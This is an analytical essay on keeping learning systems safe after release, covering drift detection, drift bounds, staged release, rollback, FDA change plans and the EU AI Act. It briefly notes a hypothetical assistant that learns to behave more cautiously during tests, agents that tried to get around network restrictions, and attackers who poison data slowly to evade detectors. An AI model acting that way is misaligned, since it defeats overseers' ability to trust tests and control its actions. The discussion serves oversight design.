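Manheim's example is a program that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An attacker could post messages designed to teach it to ban innocent users. A change-point detector, which looks for shifts in the statistics of incoming data, might flag a change in the accounts' behavior. The program could then stop, or leave the new data out of its training, until a person had reviewed the change. The reviewer could check other data sources to see whether the shift was widespread or looked like an attack. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018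 and called the idea essentially a stopgap.

A detector can miss slow change if it compares new data only with recent data. Suppose it compares a plant's average temperature each week with the week before and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5°F. A drift of 0.1°F a week would add up to 5.2°F in a year without an alarm. A detector that compared each week with the original tests would raise an alarm in the sixth week, but it would also raise false alarms every summer unless it allowed for the weather. An attacker could evade the first detector by changing the data a little at a time.

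Some changes are hard to detect with any comparison. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) warns that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. He describes an image-recognition network trained on six classes of object and then shown pictures of four others. The network failed to distinguish many of the new pictures from familiar ones, because it had learned only the features needed to tell the original six classes apart.

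A record of violations can also miss dangerous events. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car may record that it kept the required distance. People who review only this record would see no reason to change the limit. Dietterich suggests calculating what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

He also asks which repairs a system could safely make by itself, and suggests adding a newly discovered hazard to its route planner, since this only restricts where the car can go. A reasonable policy would be to let programs tighten limits immediately but require people to approve any loosening. Tightening can still cause harm, though. In the cooling plants, contradictory limits sometimes left the controller with no permitted action.

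The people who set the limits can also become less strict over time. Dietterich lists budget and staff cuts among the disturbances to a system's safety, and notes that systems tend to move towards the edges of what is safe. A reviewer may receive many requests to loosen a limit, each seeming too small to refuse.

### Freezing, staged release and rollback

Nobody can write a complete set of limits for a language model, so people mostly supervise versions of the model. They usually train it, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. Freezing the weights ensures that users get the same model that was tested.

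In a staged release, only a small share of users get the new version at first. Suppose people use a service 100,000 times a day and 1% of those uses go to the new version. A fault that affects one use in 100 would appear about ten times on the first day. A fault that affects one in 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing that day, and the company would have to wait a month for a 95% chance of seeing it. Like random sampling, staged release can easily miss rare faults. It can also miss slow change if the company compares each version only with the one before.

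Rollback means returning to an earlier version. This requires keeping a complete copy of that version, including any memory or instructions that affect the system's behaviour. The company must also remove bad data that the faulty version collected, or the next round of training may bring the fault back. The old version may also no longer suit the conditions, for example because the equipment has become dirtier.

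### When a test result expires

If a model's weights keep changing after release, users no longer have the model that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) calls this continual learning and illustrates it with CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that learns from users' corrections.

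CodeBot passes its tests before release, but it could become less safe afterwards without anyone attacking it. Security researchers might teach it about software flaws during legitimate work. Users who object when it refuses a request often have a good reason, so it might learn to give in whenever somebody objects. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Testing it more often would not fully solve this last problem, because it could also learn from the tests.

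Experiments with ordinary retraining suggest that the danger is real. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older language model, fell by 47.8 points, from about 91 to 44, after researchers adapted it to a series of specialist fields using LoRA, a common training method that needs fewer computing resources. Mixing safety examples into the training data kept the score at 64.8, and a method designed to protect the model's safety training kept it at 85.2. The researchers chose the training data, so these results do not show how fast a model would change if it learned from real users.

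The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a "drift bound", a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state, and retesting the model when it exceeds that limit. It also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. Developers could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update, but researchers do not yet have mature tools for this.

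### Continual learning in frontier models by late 2026

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Research later in the year gives no clear sign that this had changed. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still treats a frozen file as the normal way to release a model, and tests an alternative on published Qwen3 and Gemma models. *Thomson* (2026) uses "continual learning" to mean further training from an existing model, and argues that evaluators must establish what changed from the starting version.

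In late 2026, therefore, developers probably still updated frontier models in separate versions. Outsiders can't easily confirm this because developers disclose little about how often they change a model. Some narrower products already came close to continual learning. Cursor, for example, could release a new version of its code-suggestion model and gather data for the next within two hours.

An agent with frozen weights can still change through its own memory, although a harmful note is easier to delete than a habit stored in the weights. Testing before release does not cover what happens during training, when some of OpenAI's agents tried to get around network restrictions.

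### Measuring change from the tested version

A limit on the size of each update does little to limit the total change. Suppose each update may raise a controller's gain by 1% over the last version. After 200 updates, the gain could be

1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3

times its original value, although every update passed. At one update every two hours, this would take less than 17 days.

The bound therefore has to be relative to the version that people tested. If the gain may never be more than 10% above the tested value, the rule blocks the tenth consecutive update. A person can then order a new test or keep the previous version. Approving the current gain as the new reference without a new test would bring the problem back, since 21 increases of 10% also multiply the gain by about 7.4.

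A small change in a neural network's weights can still cause a large change in its behaviour. Liu and colleagues worked with models that store each weight as one of 16 values. Their method lets new training move a weight only within the range of numbers that round to its stored value. Rounding the updated weights then recovers the released file exactly, and users can remove the update without affecting that file.

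This drift bound is unusually precise, and the rollback is reliable. But in one sequence of updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 8.2 points after the first new task. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original test results still apply to the updated model. A company would need to bound the model's test results as well as its weights.

### Change plans for medical devices

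The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some device updates in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. US law has provided for such plans since December 2022.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the current version of the guidance (2025) retains:

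- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together

The 2024 text recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of emergencies, and a new version is allowed to be at most two percentage points worse. If each update lowers detection by one point, every version passes a comparison with the one before, but the third fails against the original. Comparing only with the original can also hide a loss. If one update raised detection to 95% and the next lowered it to 89%, that comparison would show a drop of one point instead of six.

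If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will monitor devices in use and whether it has criteria for returning them to an earlier version. Test data must stay separate from training data, and a manufacturer that reuses test data needs safeguards against gradually fitting the device to that data.

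Plans can cover automatic updates, including ones that differ between hospitals. The FDA considers these more complex and suggests setting explicit limits on what they can change. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may break the law.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so a company could combine automatic limits with human monitoring.

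Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. For example, a hiring program that learns only from the people it recommended may never receive evidence that it wrongly rejected others.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the American plans, but FDA staff review a device manufacturer's plan, while many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems.

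Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming, without evidence or a clear definition, that human oversight works. Standards bodies have to work out what oversight means in practice. A company might give an operator training and a stop button but still have nobody who would notice a slow drift.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

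### What waiting for approval costs

Updates provide no benefit while they wait for approval. Suppose a cooling controller finds one improvement a day, each saving £10 a day once in use, and testing a new version costs £5,000. Testing every day would cost £5,000 a day. Testing every 90 days would cost only £56 a day, but the delay would forfeit savings of about £445 a day on average. Testing every 30 days would bring the combined cost of tests and lost savings to about £310 a day.

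The best interval in this example is about

√(2 × 5,000 / 10) ≈ 32 days.

If each test needed a quarter of the resources, the best interval would only halve, because of the square root. The calculation also assumes that every update is an improvement. If some are harmful, waiting has a benefit that the formula leaves out.

A strict drift bound can limit learning even when approval is quick. When Liu and colleagues taught a model six tasks in sequence, its score on newly taught material fell from 0.76 to 0.38. They periodically produced a new reference file to make room for further learning, but each new file would need its own tests.

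Approval in advance can also delay improvements that nobody expected. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to detect medical emergencies better and finds that it can now also predict them. Because the plan did not include prediction, the manufacturer must make a new submission before offering this feature. People could die because of the delay if the predictions are good, but the planned tests were not designed to show whether they are.

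Delaying approval can be dangerous when the system's surroundings are changing. As a chiller gets dirtier, a frozen controller may move closer to the temperature limit every week while its replacement waits for approval. Automatically tightening the limit would keep the plant safe for a while but use more electricity.
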